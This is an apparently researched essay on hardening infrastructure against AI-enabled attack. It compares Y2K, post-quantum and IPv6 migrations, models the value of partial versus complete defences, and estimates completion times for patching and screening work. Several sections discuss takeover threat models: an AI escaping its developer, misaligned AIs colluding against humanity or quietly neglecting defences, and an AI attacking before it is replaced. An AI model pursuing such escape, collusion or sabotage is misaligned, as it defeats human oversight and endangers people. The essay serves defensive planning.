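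### One mistake in millions of programs

Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, around $1 per character in the early 1960s. A program that stored 1998 as "98" and 2005 as "05" could calculate the time between them as 93 years, or as minus seven. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* explains that these errors could crash a computer, produce obviously wrong results, or corrupt records without anyone noticing until much later.

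The committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs, written in more than 500 programming languages, so no single tool could repair them all. Billions of small chips in pumps, traffic lights and other equipment also kept track of dates, and nobody knew how many of them mattered.

### How analysts counted the code

The size of the problem was as uncertain then as the total amount of code in the world is now. Much business software was written in the programming language COBOL. Flood, a technology journalist, wrote that "no-one really knows" how much COBOL there was, and gave an estimate of 50 billion lines in use. ADTmag's *Y2K The cost of test* (2001) gives more than 200 billion.

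Gartner, a market analysis firm, produced the best-known cost estimate. It multiplied 575 billion lines of code of all kinds by $1.10 a line, which gives about $630 billion, usually quoted as $600 billion. In Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996), Charles Billingsley of a rival firm, Input, objected that about 80% of date routines did no arithmetic with dates and could stay as they were. That would cut the cost to $120 billion. Bruce Hall of Gartner replied that companies would have to check all their software to find the harmless routines. He added that one client had found a million date routines in 55 million lines of code, and that 75% of the routines might need fixing.

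Hall's first point matters more than the percentages. If most of the cost is in searching, the total depends mainly on how much code there is to search, and having fewer flaws per line reduces it only a little.

Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, counted function points, which measure what a program does instead of how long it is. Tech Monitor gives his inputs:

- 1.7 billion function points in 36 million applications (estimated by Jones)
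- 8% of them sensitive to dates (estimated by Jones)
- $534 to repair each one (estimated by Jones)

These multiply to about $73 billion, close to the $70 billion he expected initial software repairs to cost in the United States. The 36 million applications are therefore probably American, although the Senate committee used the same number when discussing a worldwide problem.

### Forecasts and final costs

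| Estimate | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 1996 | $56 billion | |
| Gartner, 1996 | $600 billion | |
| Jones, including litigation and damages | $1.6 trillion | $277 billion |
| Commerce Department, November 1999 | | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, cited in February 2000 | $320 billion | $134 billion |
| Gartner, cited in February 2000 | | $150–225 billion |
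| A Newsweek journalist, cited in February 2000 | $500 billion | |

The last three rows come from the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). *Y2K Aftermath* says that the worldwide cost may never be known. Even the estimates for the United States, made when the work was nearly over, differ by a factor of two. If the world spent $320 billion to $500 billion, Gartner's early figure was 20% to 90% too high, which is fairly accurate for a product of two rough guesses. Input's estimate was too low by a factor of six to nine.

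Part of Input's error came from assuming that the 1,000 largest corporations would pay $28 billion, half the world's bill. The Commerce Department study *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* reports that the Fortune 500 companies in the United States alone were spending more than $35 billion (Brown and Campbell, 1999).

Companies also underestimated their own costs. The Senate committee listed earlier and later estimates for ten large firms. AT&T's rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's rose from $8 million to $30 million. The total for all ten rose by 77%, if we take the midpoint wherever a firm gave a range. By contrast, Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* reported estimates of up to $25 billion for the federal government in October 1995, but the final cost was about $8.3 billion.

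### Sixty lines an hour

Two organisations published enough detail to calculate how fast they expected people to work. The Social Security Administration expected 30 million lines of code to take 300 employee-years, or about 56 lines an hour if a year has 1,800 working hours. The railway company Union Pacific expected 12 million lines to take 200,000 hours, or 60 lines an hour. Both rates come from plans rather than records of completed work, but they agree closely.

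The earlier estimate of 280 person-years to review the Great Refactor's 100 million lines of translated code may be too low. It was based on 200 lines an hour, and at the Y2K rate of 60 lines an hour the review would take about 930 person-years. Review could go faster than the Y2K rate, because Union Pacific's hours also covered converting the programs. But it could also go slower, because reviewers of a Rust translation would have to look for every kind of mistake, not only date errors.

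Repairing a date was usually easy once someone had found it. An official at the Social Security Administration called it "an easy problem" except that "you have to go through your code". Brown and Campbell say most of the money went on searching for errors and testing the repairs. They estimate that testing alone accounted for up to half the cost, while ADTmag reports an industry projection of 50–60%. This supports Sistany's view that writing a patch is a small part of fixing software.

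Testing took so long because repairs could cause new faults. Some experts told Brown and Campbell that 5–10% of software was still defective after people had fixed and extensively checked it.

### Why the work bunched up at the end

The Social Security Administration began its Y2K repairs in 1989, but few others started so early. Tech Monitor reported a survey of 100 Fortune 500 companies before the deadline, in which only 20% were carrying out a repair plan and two thirds had no detailed plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* puts total American spending at $114 billion from 1995 to 2001, with $32 billion in 1998 and $29 billion in 1999. Input had expected companies to spread the work over eight to ten years, but Hall had correctly said that most of it would have to happen before 2000.

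Late starters could use tools and advice that earlier ones had developed. The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, also credits federal leadership, regular reporting and partnerships between agencies and companies.

### Which systems came first

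Organisations separated the systems their main work depended on, which they called mission-critical, from the rest. They often left the less critical systems until the last minute or until after New Year, when they could find the problems by seeing what failed. Brown and Campbell cite a survey in which about 10% of businesses planned to "fix on failure" for equipment with embedded chips.

Organisations had to know what they owned before they could set priorities. Many discovered that their inventories were wrong or missing, and some documented their old systems for the first time.

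Organisations also saved time with partial repairs. In a method called windowing, a program keeps its two-digit years but treats, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This avoids changing every stored date, but the program will go wrong again in 2030. Some organisations, especially abroad, set their computers' clocks back, which counts only as a mitigation when measuring remediation coverage.

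### Was the repair necessary?

Almost nothing serious went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been justified because doing less was too risky. Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He is an economist who had published sceptical articles before 2000.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no significant failures. Supporters of the spending answered that such countries used fewer computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country like Italy, and points out that countries with older software should have had more trouble.

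The committee offered other explanations, including clock rollbacks, multinational companies that repaired their foreign sites, and staff ready to switch to manual operation. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. Italy's experience is good evidence that in many places it would have been enough to repair critical systems and fix the others only if they failed, but not that doing nothing would have been safe.

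Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available early in 1999. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur that year and about twice as many later. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero, even with no further repairs. But many systems had already had repairs by then, so this doesn't show that the earlier work was unnecessary. According to the Los Angeles Times figures, about a quarter of American spending was in 1999, and even stopping repairs immediately would have saved little more than that.

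Embedded chips are a clearer case of overestimation. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Testing a random sample a few years earlier could have prevented a lot of worry and some unnecessary replacements.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing failed, while one who waited risked blame and lawsuits. The same incentives could affect spending on AI security. A successful programme and an unnecessary one can both end with no disaster, so they are hard to tell apart unless someone arranges a comparison beforehand. Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

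### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists. The remedy is to migrate to post-quantum encryption, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The figures for this migration and the next come from general knowledge and were not rechecked against the original documents, so they are less reliable than the Y2K figures. Official deadlines may have changed since 2025.

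In 2022 the White House set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November it proposed discouraging the most common older methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. The White House estimated in July 2024 that moving federal systems to the new standards would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. That is close to what the federal government spent on Y2K, without adjusting for inflation, but spread over a longer period.

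Federal agencies first had to inventory their vulnerable encryption, giving priority to their most valuable and highest-impact systems and to those holding data that would still be sensitive in 2035. Fixing a system can be urgent even if its equipment is due for replacement, because the messages it sends today may need to stay secret for decades.

The move to post-quantum encryption has been fastest where a few companies control the software at both ends of a connection. By late 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption to agree on keys. Browser makers had switched it on through ordinary updates, so users didn't have to do anything. But the digital certificates that prove a website's identity had hardly begun to change, and equipment with encryption built into its hardware may need replacing.

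### A migration with no deadline

Every device on the internet needs an address, and the old system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion. Engineers published its successor, IPv6, in 1995. Google measures the share of its users who connect through IPv6. The approximate figures are:

| Start of year | Share of Google's users on IPv6 |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% |
| 2016 | 10% |
| 2020 | 30% |
| 2024 | 45% |

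Almost three decades after the IPv6 standard appeared, more than half of users still connected over IPv4. A network that adopted IPv6 early gained little and had to pay to run both, because it still needed IPv4 to reach everyone else. Network operators also made the shortage of IPv4 addresses less urgent by letting many devices share one address.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Y2K | Post-quantum encryption | IPv6 |
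|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds of billions of lines (estimated) | Most systems that use public-key encryption | Nearly every network |
| Cost | About $100 billion in the US | $7.1 billion for US federal civilian systems (forecast) | No reliable total |
| Duration | Mostly 1995 to 1999 | 2022 to 2035 (planned) | Since 1995, unfinished |
| Slowest step | Searching and testing | Probably finding the encryption and replacing old equipment | Getting each network to switch |

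Y2K shows that organisations can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on repairs, but it was an easier problem than AI-enabled attack in several ways. Programmers knew exactly what the mistake was, and everyone had the same immovable deadline. Companies also expected to suffer from their own failures if they ignored the problem. The harm from many security flaws falls on someone else, as when attackers use a household router to attack a bank.

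The date repairs also faced no adversary choosing which flaws to exploit. If 5% of repaired programs still handled dates badly, they caused scattered errors that staff could correct. If a hardening programme leaves 5% of programs vulnerable, an attacker can look for those and concentrate on them. Waiting for a failure before fixing a flaw is also much riskier with an attacker, because a break-in may stay hidden for months. The Senate committee worried about attackers in 1999, but mainly because companies were sending sensitive code to outside firms for repair, some of them overseas. A hardening programme that gives outsiders or AI systems access to critical code would create the same risk.

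The move to post-quantum encryption resembles AI hardening more closely, because both involve an adversary and an uncertain deadline. But the replacement encryption is already known, while many of the flaws a stronger AI could find are not. The switch to IPv6 is a better guide to how long it would take to harden routers and small utilities, whose owners have little reason to act and can keep using what they have.

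All of these programmes began before today's AI, which can search code and write simple repairs cheaply. If testing was 50–60% of the Y2K effort and AI had done all the rest, people would have had 40–50% less work, and the same staff could have finished at most about twice as fast. AI that also wrote and ran the tests could have saved more. It would have helped less with equipment that engineers had to visit or replace.

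## How complete would hardening have to be?

Closing 99% of the ways into a system can stop almost every attack or hardly any, depending on what an attack requires. If a single opening is enough, the attacker only has to find one that defenders missed. If an attack has to get past several defences in a row, it may usually fail even when each defence is mediocre. Much of the dispute about hardening is about which case better describes an attack by a very capable AI.

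### The case that only near-perfection helps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would probably wipe out humanity. On the book's website, they say hardening the world against even the most foreseeable attacks "would be the most difficult thing humanity has ever done" and almost surely wouldn't work.

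Part of their argument is that defences people already know how to build have gaps. If American suppliers had to screen DNA orders, an AI could pay a laboratory in another country to make the DNA. It might also find a way to get past the screening. Foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls through weaknesses in the US telephone network, which regulators are struggling to fix.

The rest of their argument would apply even if someone finished all this work. An AI that couldn't use the internet or the DNA suppliers might start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. They think it would most likely use a route nobody has thought of. They add that any channel through which an AI can do good also lets it do harm, so defenders can't close every channel to an AI that people want to use. They conclude that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is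 before anyone creates it.

An older version of the argument, from online forums, is specifically about computers. An AI that can find very subtle flaws will attack whatever defenders haven't hardened, so securing most systems may achieve little. Some security specialists say that skilled testers can already break into almost any large organisation that hires them to try. On this view, most organisations are safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce, and capable AI would end that scarcity.

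*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether AI can defend against AI, calls the general principle the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defences in the other domains make no difference. This is true by definition, but it is much harder to say whether any domain meets both conditions.

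### When one opening is enough

Suppose there are n routes to a catastrophe and any one of them is sufficient. If defenders close each route with probability p, and success on one route doesn't affect the others, then

chance of closing every route = pⁿ

If each of 100 attack routes independently has a 99% chance of being closed, the chance that all of them are closed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker who can find any remaining opening therefore has about a 63% chance of success.

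| Chance of closing each route | Chance of closing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

In this model, almost all the benefit comes as defences approach completeness. Going from no defences to 90% on each route adds almost nothing to the chance of being safe, while going from 99% to 99.9% more than doubles it.

The chance of closing every route also depends heavily on how many there are. If defenders have a 99% chance of closing each route, they have a 90% chance of closing all of 10 routes but only a 0.004% chance of closing all of 1,000. Reducing the number of routes that could cause a catastrophe can therefore help more than improving the defences on each one.

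The calculation covers only routes on the defenders' list, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about routes that aren't on it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that an unlisted route exists, and that the AI would certainly find it if it exists. Closing all 100 known routes would still leave the attacker with a 50% chance of success. To answer this objection, defenders would need some reason to think that unlisted routes are rare or hard to use.

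### The case for partial hardening

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He also wants them to work without giving more power to a central authority.

Buterin applied the idea to a specific threat in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Buterin objects that the AI's abilities grow enormously in this story while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

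Buterin's discussion of pandemics shows how incomplete defences can be enough. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one. He suggests that better indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that would otherwise pass from each person to 12 others would then pass to about 0.7, although no single measure would have stopped it.

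These factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes they don't overlap. Someone who stays at home after a positive test can still infect their family, and office filters don't prevent that. If the three measures cut transmission only sixfold, each infected person would infect two others and the outbreak would keep growing. Still, the required fraction here is well below 100%. *d/acc* describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 that dies out when only 60% of people follow the basic advice, because air filtering has already slowed it.

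Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't expect people to win a conflict with it cleanly. As an invented example, suppose an AI expects to get 60% of what it wants by behaving peacefully, and either everything or nothing by attacking. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. Hardening that lowered this chance from 95% to 50% would be enough to prevent the attack.

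Deterrence works less well on an AI with little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on this point. A model that expects its developers to replace it within months may attack as soon as it has any chance of success.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that defences could prevent a sudden total victory by an AI, but not that they could keep the AI from winning the war that followed. He says France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

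### Weaker attackers and critical systems

Some forum sceptics say that hardening wouldn't matter against any kind of AI, because an AI able to take over the world by hacking could get past any realistic level of security, and a weaker one wouldn't be lethal without human help.

But people can help a weaker AI, and an attack can do a lot of damage without threatening everyone. Taking exposed controllers offline would have blocked the method used against American water systems in July 2026, whether or not it would have stopped a superintelligence.

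An AI could also be superhuman at hacking but poor at running laboratories or building robots, which take time and experiments to master. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a rushed attack by such an AI soon after it escapes from its developer. Hardening would be most useful against this kind of attack, because the AI would depend on existing weaknesses. In the essay's other scenario, an AI spreads through society and gains power gradually before it strikes. Hardening would help less in that case, because the AI would already have legitimate access to many of the systems it needed.

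Delaying an attack is useful mainly if defenders use the extra time. If a prototype AI can't break out of its test environment for another month, developers who are looking for problems may discover that it is dangerous and shut it down.

Partial hardening can also focus on the systems whose loss would be catastrophic. In an essay summarised in CoinEx's *Vitalik*, Buterin predicts that AI-assisted formal verification will lead to software with a "secure core and insecure periphery". Programs in the periphery would run in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible, so that a flaw in one couldn't spread.

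Suppose an attacker can cause a catastrophe only by breaking one of five core programs or the sandbox that separates them from everything else. If defenders secure each of these six with probability 0.99, all six are secure with probability 0.94, even if every other program is full of flaws. The probability was 0.37 when all 100 programs had to be secure.

The sandbox then becomes an attractive target, and if most of the world uses the same one, a flaw in it endangers most of the world. Some attackers don't need to reach the core because they want something in the periphery, such as a hospital's patient records. Defenders also have to identify the core correctly, which is difficult for water utilities that don't know what equipment they have.

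### When an attack needs several steps

Suppose an attacker has to steal a password, get from the office network into the control network, and then disable a safety system. If defenders block each step with probability 0.9 and the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three independent defences that each fail one time in ten stop 99.9% of attacks. Even if each failed half the time, they would stop 87.5%. The essay on offence and defence calls this the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has holes but the next layer usually covers them.

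The result changes if the attacker can try repeatedly. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Alternative chains of steps have the same effect as extra attempts. Both models are special cases of one formula:

chance of success = 1 − [1 − (1 − b)ᵏ]ⁿ

Here b is the chance of blocking one step, k is the number of steps in a chain and n is the number of independent chains or attempts. The table shows the attacker's chance of success when b is 0.9.

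| Steps needed | 1 chain | 100 chains | 1,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Two layers that each block 90% together block as much as one that blocks 99%, so 100 two-step chains give the same 63% as the first model. Adding another 90% layer to every chain offsets a tenfold increase in the number of chains. This is encouraging if adding a mediocre layer takes less work than perfecting an existing one, as it often will.

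Real chains usually share steps. Suppose an attacker has 10 options for each of the three steps, and defenders block each option with probability 0.9. The attacker has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of getting through a given step, and a 28% chance of getting through all three. There are 1,000 possible chains, but because they share steps, the attacker is less likely to succeed than with 1,000 independent ones. The attacker is still about 280 times as likely to succeed as with only one option per step.

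### What independence assumes

Defences are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another will fail. Computer defences often aren't independent. Three barriers that run on the same operating system can all fail because of one flaw in it. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, an attack on all three succeeds at least 5% of the time, which is 50 times the original estimate.

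In the first model, shared causes have the opposite effect and make it more likely that every route is closed. If the same update closes all 100 routes or none of them, and it works 99% of the time, the chance of closing them all is 99%, compared with 37% if each route is closed independently. Moving a program to a memory-safe language can also close many routes at once. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance of closing routes that share a repair, though it overestimates the protection from layers that fail together.

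Repeated attempts may not be independent either. A guard who notices nine intruders out of ten will eventually miss one, but a flawless lock holds no matter how often the same person tries it. If each barrier has a 90% chance of being flawless, a thousand attempts are no better than one, and the attacker's chance remains 0.1%. Many software defences are more like the lock, while people who answer suspicious emails are more like the guard.

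Using different AI systems to run different defences may not make those defences independent. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Kokotajlo, warned that if all the systems were misaligned (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), they could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson objected that one of them might instead expose the others in return for a deal with people. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover.

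### Which facts decide between the models

How complete hardening must be depends partly on what happens to an attacker who fails. In DNA screening, for example, policy can change this. At the coverage and accuracy that IFP proposes, a dangerous order to a random supplier gets through 28% of the time. If a refusal has no consequences, the customer can order elsewhere, and at least one of three such orders gets through 63% of the time. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the customer's chance of getting an order through stays at 28%.

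The attacker's skill also matters, because a defence that blocks 90% of criminals' attempts might block perhaps 10% of a superintelligence's. Three such defences in a row would let through 0.1% of the criminals' attacks but 73% of the superintelligence's. Testing against today's attackers can't measure how well defences would work against a superintelligence, so both sides have to rely on judgement.

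It also matters whether the attacker has to succeed everywhere. To kill nearly everyone, an AI would have to defeat many separate defences at about the same time. If ten regions protect themselves independently and the AI has a 90% chance of beating each one, it beats all ten only 35% of the time. Buterin recognises that this protection works only if the leading AI doesn't control all the local defences, can't hack them all at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need any. If all ten regions bought their defences from one supplier, the AI's chance could go back up to 90%.

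Finally, hardening depends on who builds the defences. Abram Demski pointed out in the discussion of Buterin's essay that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, which might not build defences that threatened its plans, or might build them badly. Kokotajlo thinks people might not notice, because the AIs could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop them. Davidson was more hopeful, and suggested asking human experts for their own list of the best defences and checking whether the AIs had left any out.

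Kokotajlo also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leading one would be too far behind to protect anyone. Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable if a takeover needs physical infrastructure that takes years to build. They disagree partly about how many steps a takeover would require. An AI that has to build factories first gives defenders more chances to intervene than one that can win by hacking alone.

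Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. A defence can be technically possible and still not exist when people need it. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making equipment owners legally liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand.

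Both camps would like more time. Buterin wrote in 2025 that slowing down superintelligence would make it less risky. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as making sure the world is ready when superintelligence arrives. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, people would spend the decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Spreading power could help meet Buterin's condition that no single AI controls everyone's defences.

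## Can the work be finished within a few years?

Some of the work could be finished within a few years. Disconnecting every exposed industrial system from the open internet would take about 600 person-years, and a new American law could get DNA suppliers to screen their orders by 2028 or 2029. But open-source maintainers fall further behind on reported flaws every day, and they would have to work about eight times as fast to clear the backlog in two years.

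### How to calculate a completion time

With a steady repair rate and inflow, the earlier formula applies:

completion time = stock ÷ (repair rate − inflow)

If new vulnerabilities appear at least as fast as people fix old ones, the work never ends. The work also takes at least as long as the longest step that can't be divided among more people. If a hospital tests each update for two weeks, hiring a second tester doesn't cut that to one week.

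Software rewrites show the effect of inflow. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a typical rewrite that the team expects to take nine months. After nine months, another six months of work remain because colleagues have been adding features to the old version. New work is therefore arriving two thirds as fast as the team completes it, and the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 27 months. The article says such a project can take more than two years.

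### Reported flaws in open-source software

On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. Maintainers had been patching about 3.2 a day.

- If reports stopped, clearing the backlog would take 4,458 ÷ 3.2 = 1,393 days, or 3.8 years.
- If reports keep arriving at 21 a day, maintainers will never clear it. The backlog will pass 17,000 in two years.
- To clear it in two years with reports still arriving, maintainers would need to patch 21 + 4,458 ÷ 730 = 27 flaws a day, roughly eight times the current rate.

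An eightfold increase would bring the rate to 27 fixes a day, about twice what Mozilla, a single well-staffed organisation, achieved in its best month, when it fixed 14 flaws a day. If each fix takes 4 to 38 hours, as estimated for Firefox, the work would occupy about 20 to 210 full-time people. The difficulty is that the flaws are spread over 680 projects, and an outsider who writes a fix still needs a maintainer to accept it.

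One programme tries to solve this by sending experts to work with maintainers. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits uses AI to find flaws, checks them and helps to fix them. By late August, the firm had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases and confirmed 1,357 of them. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes, and another 213 were awaiting a decision. The work had begun by 2 June, so maintainers accepted an average of at most 5.6 fixes a day.

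That rate is higher than the one on Anthropic's dashboard, and it comes from about a tenth as many projects. Reaching 27 a day would still take at least five programmes of this size. Even with experts supplying the fixes, two thirds of the confirmed bugs were still open. These projects had also chosen to take part, and others may be less receptive.

The number of flaws left to patch also depends on which ones count. If 94.2% of the dashboard's 37,966 candidates are real, the same share as among those that outside firms checked, about 35,000 flaws still need a patch. At 3.2 a day, patching them would take 30 years. Garrity calculated in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that just reporting the 23,019 candidates found by then would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. The number of unreviewed candidates has since grown to about 28,000,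 which would take 3.7 years to report at 21 a day.

Most of these candidates may not be worth reporting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If a similarly small share of findings from other scans is worth reporting, the stock is much smaller than the number of candidates.

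Some flaws will probably never be fixed. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) automatically searched GitHub for one code pattern that lets attackers reach files they shouldn't. Maintainers fixed only 14% of the reported cases. The formula doesn't apply to flaws in abandoned projects, whose users have to replace or isolate the software.

### Will the reports keep coming?

Most reports today concern old flaws that AI has only recently made easy to find. Such reports should become rarer once a model has found every flaw it can. anderegg.ca's *AI and software security the slop becomes signal* (2026) relays Mozilla's similar argument that the number of flaws is finite, so defenders can catch up.

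So far the number of reports has mostly risen. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* quotes an IBM executive who expects about 66,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, four times as many as seven years earlier, which is average growth of 22% a year. If Anthropic's reports grew at the same rate, they would rise from 21 to 31 a day within two years, and patching 27 a day would no longer be enough.

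Many reports are duplicates, though. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws in the kernel. Duplicates take up maintainers' time without adding flaws to the stock. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. If it merged duplicates before maintainers saw them, the repair rate might rise without extra staff.

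A fall in bug reports doesn't necessarily mean that software has fewer flaws. For example, Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bug bounty on 1 October because too many were invalid or irrelevant.

New code also brings new flaws. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) says that AI coding tools increase security debt, the known problems that programmers have put off fixing. Unless the tools start writing safer code, they will keep adding flaws even after AI has found all the old ones.

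### Rewriting 100 million lines

At Bun's pace of 535,496 lines in 11 days, one team would need 5.6 years to translate the 100 million lines in IFP's Great Refactor. Ten teams would need about seven months.

But the 11 days cover only the time until Sumner merged the code. On 17 June, Claude Code began using a Rust version that Willison found wasn't yet public, and the stable release followed on 20 August. The pace is much slower if we count up to either date.

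| End point for the Bun port | Days | One team | Ten teams | Teams needed to finish in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 11 | 5.6 years | 7 months | 2 |
| First use in Claude Code | About 45 | 23 years | 2.3 years | 8 |
| First stable release | About 109 | 56 years | 5.6 years | 19 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because a team can start its next translation while users try out the previous one. On the other hand, all three rows are based on the assumption that every library is as easy to translate as Bun.

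Nineteen teams is still a small number. Careful review would take more people, since finishing in three years at the Y2K rate would require 310 full-time reviewers.

New code would barely slow this work. The Linux kernel grows by about 370,000 lines every two months, but a team working at Bun's pre-merge pace could translate nearly 3 million lines in that time.

Translating all the world's software would take some 28,000 team-years even at the fastest pace, assuming there are 500 billion lines, which is only a guess. Finishing in three years would require more than 9,000 teams and, at 31 cents a line, $155 billion of model use. Nobody needs to translate all of it, so the answer depends far more on which code is considered critical than on how fast the AI works.

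### Exposed industrial systems

Here is the labour needed to take the world's exposed industrial hosts off the open internet:

- 134,000 hosts (measured by Censys)
- 8 hours each (assumed)
- 1,800 working hours in a year (assumed)

This comes to about 600 person-years, or 200 people working for three years. If each host took the 19 hours estimated earlier for a small site, plus an assumed 16 hours to trace its owner, the total would be about 2,600 person-years, which is still fewer than 900 people worldwide working for three years.

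Newly exposed hosts would add little work. Assuming owners expose 10% as many new hosts each year as are exposed now, disconnecting them would take another 60 person-years annually, at 8 hours per host.

Finding the owners could be an obstacle, though labour is not. Consumer and mobile networks contain 70% of the hosts. If internet providers refused to warn the owners of those hosts, and nobody found them another way, the campaign would stop at about 30% of hosts, however many engineers it hired. With the providers' help, it could probably reach most owners within months, judging by how quickly utilities began securing their water control screens.

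### DNA suppliers

Setting up screening is also a small job, at an estimated 210 person-years, but when it is finished depends on legislation. If the American bill became law on 1 January 2027, and suppliers had an assumed 6 to 12 months to comply once the rules were due, they would start screening between mid-2028 and the start of 2029.

Doubling the number of people who install screening software wouldn't bring that date forward, but a year's delay in Congress would push it back a year. If the EU adopted its Biotech Act in mid-2027 with a two-year transition (both assumed), European suppliers would follow in mid-2029. China has no comparable date. Suppliers anywhere could start screening before a law requires it.

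### Which inputs matter most

The time needed to clear the backlog of open-source flaws depends much more on how quickly flaws are patched and new ones are reported than on the size of the backlog. The table starts from the plan to clear the backlog in two years, with 27.1 patches and 21 new reports a day, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Completion time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years |
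| 10% more flaws in the backlog | 2.2 years |
| 10% more reports a day | 3.1 years |
| 10% fewer patches a day | 3.6 years |
| 25% fewer patches a day | Never |
| Twice as many patches a day | 4.4 months |

The results are so sensitive because the plan patches only about six more flaws a day than arrive. A 10% fall in patching removes nearly half that margin. Planners should therefore aim well above the minimum rate. A better forecast of new reports would help more than a better count of the existing backlog.

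The other three cases are different. The time needed for rewriting is proportional to the amount of critical code, and the pace varies tenfold depending on the end point. For industrial systems, the total work would be manageable even if each host took four times as many hours, but the share of owners that anyone can reach could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly all. For DNA suppliers, the date when a law takes effect matters most.

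The formula also assumes that every flaw takes the same amount of work to fix, but some take more than others. In a talk hosted by OWASP (2026), an organisation that promotes software security, researchers who studied 1,127 fixes in 20 open-source projects reported that a flaw's severity didn't predict how much work it took to fix. Maintainers who fix the critical flaws first therefore can't assume that they are also fixing the hardest ones.

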